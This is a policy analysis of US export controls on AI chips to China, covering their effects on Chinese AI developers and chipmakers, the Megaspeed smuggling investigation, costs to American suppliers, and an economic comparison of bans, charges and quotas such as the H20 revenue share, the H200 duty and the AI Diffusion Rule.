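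Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, also found that Chinese research shifted toward methods that save computing power after the controls of October 2022. Around major US policy events, developers made more of their own copies of open language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Copying rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects associated with China, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The controls may not have caused this increase, because China was promoting open-source software well before 2022 and a model as good as DeepSeek's would have attracted developers anyway.

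DeepSeek's use of Huawei's Ascend chips is perhaps the most direct evidence that the controls have slowed a leading developer. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in 2025 that using these chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still generated most of its models' output on Western hardware. By December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that the Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. A company can switch to weaker chips more easily for running a finished model than for training one, because it can divide customers' requests among many separate machines.

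It is less clear how much Chinese companies train large models on domestic chips. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checks several claims of such training against engineering estimates. One comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. China AI Dispatch describes this as exactly the capability that the controls were designed to deny. But if each chip matched an Ascend 910C, the cluster would have the computing power of about 38,000 H100s, or roughly 3 percent of Colossus 2. Meituan's claim would then show that Chinese chips can train a very large model, but not that they can match the largest American training runs.

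The controls have probably slowed China's frontier AI, but by months rather than years so far. A chip shortage may also hurt developers in ways that model rankings don't measure, because it limits how many customers they can serve and how many experiments their researchers can run. These effects may grow as companies use AI more heavily.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If most of these were H100s, the median would represent more computing power than everything now running at Horinger, while the low figure would add little to China's total. Smugglers generally conceal the real buyer or the chips' final destination. Their buyers pay extra for the risk, so a partly evaded ban acts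 somewhat like a tax whose revenue goes to the smugglers.

The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. Several accusations in the case have been conflated. Renting those chips to Chinese customers was mostly legal until November 2026. Selling chips to a company outside the United States with a Chinese parent has required a licence since late 2023, and shipping them on to China also requires one.

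In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) treats Megaspeed as a Chinese shell company. He notes that it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, no customers and no experience running data centres. It then secured a commitment from China's Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. Suppliers shipped chips to it without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper. These facts are suspicious, but they don't establish that chips went to China.

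US authorities have confirmed that they are investigating Megaspeed but have not confirmed a violation. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments said they had been looking into the company since 2024, and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The departments promised to prosecute any criminal conduct "that may have occurred". Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, after investigators asked for its sales records. McGuire cites reports that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases.

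Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company said that inspections by BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had found "no evidence" of illegal transfers. Nvidia has also called the diversion claim "debunked". The Justice Department was still investigating almost a year after the statement, so the inspections evidently did not settle the question for US authorities.

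Nvidia's responsibility is also unresolved. Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive in November 2026 but soon returned, told the Senate in December that he probably learned around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China illegally. He said he had not known that Megaspeed was diverting any. Prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness rather than a target, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026). McGuire considers how many chips were diverted to be the most important question of the hearings, and Huang did not answer it.

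### Military users

The evidence on China's military is the thinnest, although BIS gives military risk as a main reason for the controls. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported that Chinese universities on a US blacklist had obtained Nvidia chips. The blacklist therefore failed to keep the chips from these universities, but the purchases don't show what researchers did with the chips.

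A ban on sales to a whole country is a weak way to deny chips to its military. Many military projects need far fewer chips than a frontier model does, and a government can give its armed forces first claim on the chips the country has. A shortage in China would then fall mainly on civilian users. Smuggling also matters more for military use, since a few hundred chips could be enough for a weapons laboratory but would make no difference to a company competing with Colossus 2.

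*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, objects that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. It also argues that military users are unlikely to send sensitive data to foreign clouds. The second point is a persuasive objection to restrictions on remote access, at least those with a military purpose. The first is weaker, because a general-purpose model built by a civilian company can still be useful to an army, and if the company publishes the model's weights, the army can use it without the company's permission.

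### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

The controls both hurt and help Chinese chipmakers. Restrictions on equipment and memory make it harder to produce good chips, while restrictions on Nvidia's products give Chinese designers customers who have few other choices. Investors seem to expect the benefit to be large. China AI Dispatch reported in July 2026 that Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, had reached a market value of 1.01 trillion yuan although it had "barely shipped anything". *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei presented a faster schedule for its new chips in September. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

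These forecasts can't separate the effect of the controls from everything else China does to build a chip industry, including its heavy subsidies. An older case allows a better comparison. In June 2007, BIS restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military purposes. BIS had published a draft list of 77 product types in 2006 and invited comments, then dropped 18 and restricted the other 59. It considered each product's military usefulness above all, then how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere.

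Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 restricted products before 2007 with a control group of firms that had imported some of the 18 dropped products but none of the restricted ones. They measured the change in each group after 2007 and attributed the difference between the two changes to the rule. They adjusted for local conditions and for each firm's earlier growth, research spending and patenting. The data run to 2013.

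| Outcome for firms that had imported restricted products | Change in share of firms with any (percentage points) | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of restricted products from the United States | −18.2 | −89.5% |
| Imports of restricted products from all countries | −10.1 | −55.4% |
| Research and development (R&D) spending | +3.6 | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +2.8 | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to restricted products | +1.1 | +65.1% |
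| Other patent applications | +2.9 | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on applications | +2.3 | +30.4% |

The rule clearly reduced imports, and firms did not fully replace American goods with goods from other countries. They responded by doing more research, including in fields unrelated to the restricted products. Private firms account for most of the increase, and firms that had done no research before 2007 also raised their spending. But the affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison group, so the extra research did not make up for the lost imports in these years.

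Liu and colleagues also studied Chinese manufacturers that made goods like the restricted ones and sold to the affected firms. These suppliers' applications for related patents rose by 361 percent, but from a baseline close to zero. The increase was 0.07 applications per supplier, or about 90 a year across all 1,321 affected suppliers. Their other patenting did not rise significantly. The tax records used to identify suppliers begin in 2014, so the sample may include too many firms that became suppliers because they had innovated successfully after 2007.

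The results for importers mostly hold up under further checks. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, the increases in patenting and inventors remained statistically significant, but the increase in R&D spending did not. A different method that required complete data for every firm gave similar but less certain estimates. The number of patents that Chinese examiners later approved also increased, which suggests that firms were not simply copying foreign inventions.

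The chip controls will probably prompt a similar response. Chinese AI companies have lost access to a much more valuable product than most of those restricted in 2007, and they have more money to spend on a replacement. Memory makers and chip factories now have the same incentive as the suppliers in the study. The response could even be stronger, because the current controls are broader and seem likely to last.

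But a firm can hold a patent without being able to make a working chip. The 2007 rule restricted only American exports, so a Chinese firm that wanted to make a substitute could still buy most of the foreign machines it needed. The chip controls also restrict foreign-made chips and the equipment for making replacements. More research cannot quickly replace a lithography machine that took ASML decades to develop. Nvidia's chips are also improving quickly, so Huawei can make rapid progress and still fall further behind. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow from nearly 7-fold now to about 17.5-fold next year. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting productivity gains and whether the costs of such controls exceed their benefits.

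The study therefore supports the claim that the controls have made Chinese firms try harder. It is weaker evidence that these firms will succeed sooner than they would have with free access to American chips and machines.

### What American suppliers lost

The cost to American companies is easier to measure. In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024, revised 2025), Crosignani, Han and colleagues collected the dates on which BIS added 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes to the Entity List and two related lists. They used a commercial database of business relationships to find American companies that were selling to these customers when they were listed. This gave them 156 affected suppliers with usable share prices and 250 announcements between 2010 and 2022.

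In the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5 percent more than stock market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of about $130 billion across 156 suppliers.

Crosignani and colleagues also compared affected suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customers. Over the next three years, the affected suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. Their total number of customers fell, their number of American customers did not change significantly, and customers in allied countries did not make up a larger share. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, and banks charged them more for loans.

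Affected suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list. They ended 50 to 75 percent more of these relationships than they otherwise would have and formed far fewer new ones, perhaps because they feared that these customers would be listed next or would resell to listed companies. This caution could help the government by making evasion harder, but it also ends trade that nobody had judged dangerous. Meanwhile, the listed Chinese companies found new suppliers at home, and the non-American companies that already sold to them earned more revenue.

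The $130 billion reflects the profits that investors expected suppliers to lose, not the overall loss to the United States. It leaves out any benefit to national security and any gain to American customers who could buy the goods instead. The fall may also have been partly temporary. In a later study, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that the affected suppliers' share prices recovered. One possible reason is that the wave of selling had ended, in which case part of the $130 billion was a temporary loss. Another is that investors wanted higher returns for holding riskier shares, which would still be a cost to the companies.

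The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, studied thirty firms and found no harm to innovation, despite a common worry that companies with lower sales will spend less on research and fall behind. Consistent with this, Crosignani and colleagues also found that the affected suppliers cut jobs but did not significantly reduce their capital spending. Neither finding rules out slower effects, since a company may take years to cancel a line of research.

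Nvidia's experience suggests that the loss depends heavily on the state of the market. The licence requirement of April 2025 left it with H20 chips it could not sell in China, and it recorded a loss of several billion dollars on its inventory. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the following quarter and that Nvidia sold none in China. Yet its revenue from data-centre computing fell only 1 percent from the previous quarter, to $33.8 billion, so sales of other chips must have risen by more than $3.5 billion. It also sold about $650 million of H20s to customers outside China. Its total data-centre revenue then more than doubled in the year to October 2026.

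Unlike most of the companies that Crosignani and colleagues studied, Nvidia had other buyers waiting. The controls would cost Nvidia more if supply caught up with demand, because it would then have spare chips and no Chinese customers to buy them.

The controls could be worthwhile even if exporters lose a lot. Crosignani and colleagues cite theoretical work by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, who argue that a dominant country can gain from such restrictions even if they destroy some value for its own firms. They also cite a model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which selling technology to a rival helps the rival learn. In that model, broad restrictions on semiconductors could raise welfare in the country that imposes them. An exporter considers its own profit on a sale but not the future competition that the sale creates for other domestic firms, and a restriction can correct this externality.

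The conclusion depends on how Chinese firms learn. Restrictions slow their progress if they learn mainly from using and studying imported technology, but may speed it up if they learn mainly by having to make their own, as the evidence from 2007 partly suggests. These models also include only the welfare of the country imposing the controls, so China's losses do not reduce the estimated gain.

### Whether the time is worth buying

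McGuire and other supporters of the controls rely mainly on the difference in quantity. China's need for computing power is growing faster than its ability to make chips, so its shortage should get worse. The Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank where McGuire works, calculates that if China received three million H200s in 2026, it would gain more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029. Since an H200 has about the arithmetic speed of an H100, three million of them would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. The danger of loosening the controls is therefore easier to see than the benefit of having imposed them.

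Another of the think tank's claims looks exaggerated. It says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's estimates imply that a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of what Nvidia is shipping in 2026. Thirteenfold growth in a year or two is still very unlikely, so the supporters' case does not depend on the hundredfold figure.

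McGuire sees the smuggling cases as a reason to improve enforcement. He thinks Megaspeed shows the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies, which have to investigate their own customers. He supports the three bills that Congress is considering. One of them, the MATCH Act, would stop ASML from selling China the older type of advanced lithography machine that China can still buy. Critics could reply that each new rule has come after people found a way around the last one, and that enforcement costs rise as the rules reach further from the United States.

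Memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can make, so additional customers cannot make it produce many more this year. For now, this weakens Nvidia's long-standing argument that the controls hand Huawei the Chinese market and the programmers who write software for AI chips there. Additional customers still help Huawei by letting it charge higher prices, which pay for research, and by giving programmers a reason to learn its software. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Huawei's output will then depend much more on demand from customers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips.

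Chinese analysts make a similar prediction and add that the controls will drive away other customers. Chen Jing, of a Chinese research institute, told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that Washington was going to great lengths "merely to buy itself some time". He expects foreign companies to reduce their dependence on American technology because they worry about the reach of US law abroad. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025, according to Geopolitechs, that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, but the production figures contradict this. Chen's point that the controls only buy time is harder to dismiss. Many supporters would agree with it, and would say that a few years' lead in such an important technology outweighs the drawbacks.

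American sceptics doubt that the lead can be put to good use. The Cairo Review essay estimates that the disruption has cost companies hundreds of billions of dollars, a figure that looks high beside Nvidia's growth and the recovery in suppliers' share prices. Its more serious objection is that China has less reason to join an agreement on dangerous AI systems if it sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back, and no such agreement can work without China. The essay also warns that if the Chinese government believed American companies were close to a decisive advantage, it might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of those companies' chips. Some supporters of the controls expect instead that having fewer chips will eventually lead China to accept terms it would now refuse. There is little evidence for either prediction, and the studies of share prices and patents cannot account for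 diplomatic or security harms of this kind.

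## Would a charge or a quota distort less than a ban?

A ban on exports stops every sale, including those where the buyer would gain much more than anyone else would lose. A charge lets the sale go ahead if the buyer is willing to pay for the harm as well as the chip. A quota limits how many chips sellers can export, and price, a queue or an official determines who gets them. The United States has tried charges on two of Nvidia's chips since 2025. It also wrote a quota system for most of the world, but never enforced it.

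### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that foreign demand for an AI chip is Q = 100 − P, where Q is thousands of chips and P is the price in thousands of dollars. Each chip costs $20,000 to supply and does $30,000 of harm to security. Competing suppliers would sell at cost, so foreign buyers would take 80,000 chips. Their total gain, in millions of dollars, is the area between the demand curve and the price, and subtracting the harm gives the net surplus:

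½ × 80 × 80 − 30 × 80 = 3,200 − 2,400 = 800.

A charge of $30,000 per chip raises the price to $50,000 and cuts sales to 50,000 chips. Buyers gain $1,250 million. The government collects $1,500 million, which equals the remaining harm, so the net surplus is $1,250 million. No other quantity gives a larger surplus, because the last buyer values the chip at its full cost of $50,000, including the harm. A ban eliminates both the harm and the gains, so the surplus is 0.

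A charge of 25 percent of the sale price does much less. Suppliers must keep $20,000 per chip, so the price rises to $20,000 ÷ 0.75, or about $26,700. The government receives about $6,700 per chip, less than a quarter of the harm, and the surplus is about 978.

These sums include foreign buyers' gains, which an exporting government might not count. The last column of the table excludes those gains. It is calculated on the assumption that the suppliers belong to the exporting country and that all the harm falls on that country.

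| Policy | Price ($ thousand) | Chips sold (thousand) | Net surplus for everyone ($ million) | Net surplus for the exporting country ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free competitive sale | 20 | 80 | 800 | −2,400 |
| 25% charge, competitive suppliers | 26.7 | 73.3 | 978 | −1,711 |
| Charge of 30, competitive suppliers | 50 | 50 | 1,250 | 0 |
| Ban | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monopolist, no charge | 60 | 40 | 1,200 | 400 |
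| Monopolist, charge of 30 | 75 | 25 | 938 | 625 |

If each chip does $90,000 of harm, the ban is best, because a chip's full cost, including the harm, is then $110,000 and no buyer values one at more than $100,000. A charge of $90,000 would have the same effect as a ban, because nobody would pay it. Replacing a ban with a charge can make matters worse if the rate is too low. The 25 percent charge becomes worse than a ban once the harm exceeds about $43,000 per chip, although a charge equal to the harm would still beat the ban at any level of harm below $80,000.

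Market power changes the result again. Without a charge, a monopolist would sell only 40,000 chips, fewer than the efficient 50,000. A charge of $30,000 would cut sales to 25,000 and lower the total surplus, an example of the problem of the second best. The exporting country still gains from the charge, because the monopolist ignores the security harm and the country does not count the loss to foreign buyers who go without. Nvidia is somewhere between the two cases, with large margins but growing competition.

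The example also assumes that suppliers can make as many chips as buyers want. In a shortage, the true cost of sending a chip to China is what another customer would have paid for it. That could be well above $20,000, in which case a ban destroys less value than in the example.

### The 15 percent deal on the H20

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain chips to China, including the H20, in return for export licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. The government published no regulation to put the deal into effect. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected the payment but no rule yet required it, and that paying could expose the company to lawsuits.

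The deal raised almost no money. Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the government's share would have been at most $7.5 million.

The legal difficulty is that the US Constitution says "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has read this strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the amount depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the services the shipper used. A charge set as a percentage of revenue has the same defect. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids fees for processing a licence application. Defenders of the deal could reply that the companies paid voluntarily, or that a chip shipped from Taiwan to China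 is not exported from an American state. The companies that paid were the obvious ones to sue, but wanting the licences gave them a reason not to.

### The 25 percent charge on the H200

The terms for the H200 avoid an explicit export tax by charging for the chip when it enters the United States. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposed a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips from 15 January under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The duty does not apply to chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs or public agencies, among other uses, so it falls mainly on chips on their way to another country.

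A seller would normally avoid such a duty by shipping directly from Taiwan to China. But shipments from abroad still face a presumption of denial, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes. An H200 therefore has to travel from Taiwan to the United States, where customs collects the duty, before it can go to China. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but the White House ruled that out.

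This arrangement has a stronger legal basis than the H20 deal, though a challenger could argue that a duty with so many domestic exemptions is really a tax on exports. It is poorly designed as a charge for security harm. The official reason for the duty is American dependence on foreign chips, which hardly changes when a chip passes through the country on its way to China. The duty also depends on the chip's price rather than its computing power. If an H200 costs $30,000, the duty is $7,500, or about 47 cents per unit of TPP. If an H20 cost about $12,000, the 15 percent share was $1,800, or 76 cents per unit. At those prices, the charge per unit of computing power fell by more than a third, even though the percentage rose from 15 to 25.

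### How China responded

The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips arrived at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology and had begun to ration imports.

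China had in effect introduced its own quota. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that each approved company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips under its US licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an earlier estimate that approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips. Chinese officials wanted companies to train models on these chips and run finished models on Chinese processors where possible. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips by November.

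Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. If customs valued them at their sale price, the duty came to about $600 million. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The licensing policy and the duty remain in place, but Nvidia's sales forecast includes no sales of these chips to China.

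Reuters' sources also said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $18 billion, more than seven times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Kessler had also said in July that Hong Kong had received very few. So the stockpile may be smaller than the sources believed, or much of it may have arrived without a licence.

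Scarcity drove up the price of the chips. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $900,000, about three times the price a year earlier. The increase was around $75,000 per chip, ten times the American duty. Other causes, such as the memory shortage, may account for part of it, but much of the increase probably went to intermediaries who could get chips past both governments. The H200 sales are poor evidence of how a 25 percent charge affects demand, because China's import limits restricted purchases much more than the charge did.

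### Does a revenue share encourage risky sales?

A government that earns money from exports has a reason to approve them, and critics of both deals feared that it would trade security for revenue. In the invented market with competing suppliers, a government interested only in revenue would charge $40,000 per chip. Suppliers would sell 40,000 chips, and the government would collect $1.6 billion. If each chip does $30,000 of harm, this is slightly too few sales. But the government would set the same charge if each chip did $90,000 of harm, and the sales would then cause $3.6 billion of damage. A government that seeks only revenue does not always allow too many sales, but because it ignores the harm, it would allow them even when the right number is zero.

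In practice the temptation seems weak. A $600 million duty is about three times BIS's annual budget, but the money goes to the Treasury and is tiny compared with federal spending of about $7 trillion a year. The H200 decision had stronger political causes, since it followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang.

The effect on bargaining is probably more serious than the revenue. Once a government has accepted money for permission it had refused on security grounds, companies may reasonably treat other restrictions as negotiable. Allied governments may also be less willing to make their own companies give up sales. A fixed charge per unit of TPP, set by Congress and applied only after security officials had approved the buyer, would leave less to negotiate. But Congress cannot tax exports either, so it would need an import duty or another indirect method.

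### When a limit on quantity is safer than a price

If a regulator knew the demand curve exactly, it could set a charge of $30,000 or a quota of 50,000 chips and get the same result. In "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which is better when the regulator has to choose before it knows what the market will do. Under a charge, a surprise in demand changes the number of chips sold. Under a quota, it changes the price. For straight-line curves, his result for this market is:

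advantage of a charge over a quota = σ² × (b − d) ÷ 2b².

Here σ² is the variance of the demand curve's height, which measures how uncertain demand is. As sales rise, buyers' valuations fall at rate b and the harm from each additional chip rises at rate d. Greater uncertainty makes the choice of instrument more important but doesn't change which one is better. A charge is better if b is larger than d, and a quota is better if d is larger.

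Suppose demand is equally likely to be 80 − P or 120 − P. If every chip does $30,000 of harm, d is zero. The charge then leads to sales of either 30,000 or 70,000 chips, which is the best quantity for that level of demand. A quota of 50,000 allows too many sales in the first case and too few in the second, and loses $200 million either way.

Now suppose the first 30,000 chips are harmless, and each further thousand chips raises the harm from the next chip by $1,500. The 50,000th chip still does $30,000 of harm, but the 70,000th does $60,000. The quota is now better under the formula, because d is 1.5 and b is only 1. When demand is high, the best quantity is 58,000 chips, but buyers facing the charge take 70,000. When demand is low, the best quantity is 42,000, but they take 30,000. In each case the charge loses $180 million and the quota loses $80 million.

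Whether a charge or a quota is better for AI chips therefore depends on the type of harm. If a rival needs a large number of chips for a dangerous training run, harm rises sharply near that number and a quota is safer. If chips mainly help foreign companies compete, each one may do about the same harm, which favours a charge. Military research may follow neither pattern, because it can need few chips. Most of the harm would then come from the first few hundred, and neither a quota of tens of thousands nor a moderate charge would prevent it.

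Uncertainty about the harm affects Weitzman's comparison only if the harm and demand move together. The economist Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that a limit on quantity becomes more attractive when the two rise together. This could easily happen with AI. A developer that discovers how to build a much more capable and dangerous system will want more chips just when selling them does the most harm, and it will probably be willing to pay the charge.

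A government can also combine a charge and a quota. The H200 terms include both the duty and BIS's cap on shipments to China. The charge can discourage low-value purchases in ordinary times, and the cap can stop a surge. But BIS's cap is tied to American sales, so it would loosen during a worldwide boom, when, by Weitzman's argument, it should hold steady.

### The country caps of the AI Diffusion Rule

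The largest planned experiment with chip quotas was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025. The rule left 18 close allies almost free to buy AI chips and kept the restrictions on China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, received a cap of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

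A country could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year did not count toward the cap. BIS planned to approve applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards, which would have favoured whoever applied first.

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's summary, says the rule was meant to keep adversaries from getting the inputs for advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The caps suited the second aim fairly well, since a country limited to 50,000 H100s could host only a sixth of the computing power in the largest data centre of mid-2025. They suited the first less well, because India had the same cap as Switzerland despite having about 160 times the population, and because a smuggler needs only one country with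 weak enforcement.

The rule would also have given part of the value of the scarce chips to American hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A company that passed a security review could have built data centers exempt from the country caps if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one capped country. A Polish or Indian company that could not buy enough chips would have had to rent computing power from such a provider.

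The caps never limited anyone. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. Companies and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster.

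BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, and for eighteen months exporters had to work out which parts still mattered. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) mentions that BIS sent exporters a reminder in May 2026 about what the informal rescission had left in force. This uncertainty did harm of its own, since a company planning a data centre needs to know several years ahead how many chips it can buy.

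A replacement nearly appeared in early 2026. Press reports in March described a draft rule that would have set stricter licence conditions for larger orders of computing power. Installations of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips would have gone through a simple review. For 200,000 or more, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances and promise investment in American AI. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that BIS sent a rule, probably the same draft, for White House review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March.

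Unlike a fixed cap, such a schedule lets a large buyer proceed if it accepts more scrutiny, which is sensible if harm rises with cluster size. But a threshold also encourages buyers to split their orders or stop just below it, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the limits. The requirement to invest has nothing to do with security, and works like a charge that the buyer pays to American companies instead of the Treasury.

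### Who should get the permitted chips?

A quota still needs a rule for choosing among buyers. In the invented market, a limit of 50,000 chips gives the best total result only if the chips go to the 50,000 uses that buyers value most. The right to buy is then worth $30,000 per chip, or $1.5 billion in total, and the allocation rule determines who receives that money.

An auction would give the value of the licences to the government. Companies would bid up to $30,000 for each one, and the result would be the same as under the charge. Officials would also learn from the bids what access is worth, which they otherwise have to guess from black-market prices. However, a buyer with military backing could easily outbid a retailer, so BIS would have to screen bidders first. A dominant seller might also buy up the licences and keep prices high. In the United States, courts might well treat the proceeds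 as a tax on exports.

The GAIN AI Act, which Congress removed from the defence bill in December 2025, would have required a company selling advanced chips to China or another country of concern to certify that it had offered the chips to American customers and had no unfilled American orders. Amazon and Microsoft, which would have moved ahead of Chinese customers, supported the bill, and Nvidia opposed it. BIS's conditions for H200 licences include a version of this requirement.

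Domestic priority does not target security harm. Suppose an American company values a chip at $35,000 and a Chinese company values it at $60,000. Giving the chip to the American company loses $25,000 of value, which is worthwhile only if the export would have done at least that much harm. The rule's strictness also depends on chip supply rather than on how dangerous the buyer is. It amounts to a ban in a shortage, when American orders are always waiting, and restricts nothing when chips are plentiful. American customers might also over-order to keep their place in the queue.

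Cap-and-trade gives companies a limited number of allowances and lets them buy and sell the surplus. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes this for the computation companies use to run AI models, with the aim of lowering emissions and improving access for academics and small companies, rather than security. The paper reviews two ways of giving allowances away. Under grandfathering, each company receives a fraction of its past use, so the biggest users get the most. Under benchmarking, a company's allowance depends on its output and on an efficiency standard.

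For example, suppose two companies answer a million queries each. One uses 10 units of computation per query and the other uses 6, and the benchmark is 90 percent of their average, or 7.2. The first company exceeds the benchmark by 2.8 million units, and the second has 1.2 million to sell. After buying those, the first must still save 1.6 million units or pay a penalty. The second company earns money from its efficiency, an opportunity Bornstein and Bedi want to create for smaller developers.

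But a benchmark of this kind does not limit the total. If both companies answer twice as many queries, they receive twice as many allowances. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold while emissions from AI kept rising, because people used it more. Companies already have a strong reason to save computation, because they pay for chips and electricity. The market failure is in the emissions, and a carbon price would target those directly without penalising a data centre that runs on clean power. Bornstein and Bedi raise the same objection to a general electricity tax on data centres. The scheme would also do little for security, since an efficient model can be as dangerous as a wasteful one.

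Sastry and colleagues describe two speculative tools for changing the overall pace of AI development. A compute quota would limit how much computing power companies or countries could add. A compute reserve would be a public stock of capacity that an authority could expand or release, somewhat as governments do with oil.

A general quota makes sense only if the harm comes from the total amount of AI computing in the world, for instance because developers are moving faster than anyone can make their systems safe. Weitzman's argument might then favour a quota over a charge, since the harm could rise sharply as computing grows. But a quota would also raise prices for harmless users, and existing owners of chips would profit from the scarcity. If only one country imposed it, the quota would mostly push new data centres abroad.

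A reserve is more flexible, because the authority could take chips off the market when development seemed dangerously fast and rent out capacity during a shortage. But its purchases would raise prices for everyone else, and chips, unlike oil, become outdated. If an authority bought 100,000 chips for $3 billion and left them in a warehouse, within a few years they would be of little use for training frontier models. A practical reserve would need to consist of working data centres, rented out on contracts that let the authority take the capacity back at short notice.

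## Can controls be aimed at particular users and uses?

A country-wide ban treats a hospital in Shanghai and a weapons laboratory alike because neither the seller nor BIS can see what happens to a chip after it ships. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews the engineering behind proposals for narrower controls. Export rules depend on someone being able to check the buyer after the sale, detect diversion through other countries and stop restricted companies from renting chips they may not buy. Ansari finds that the rules themselves provide none of these abilities.

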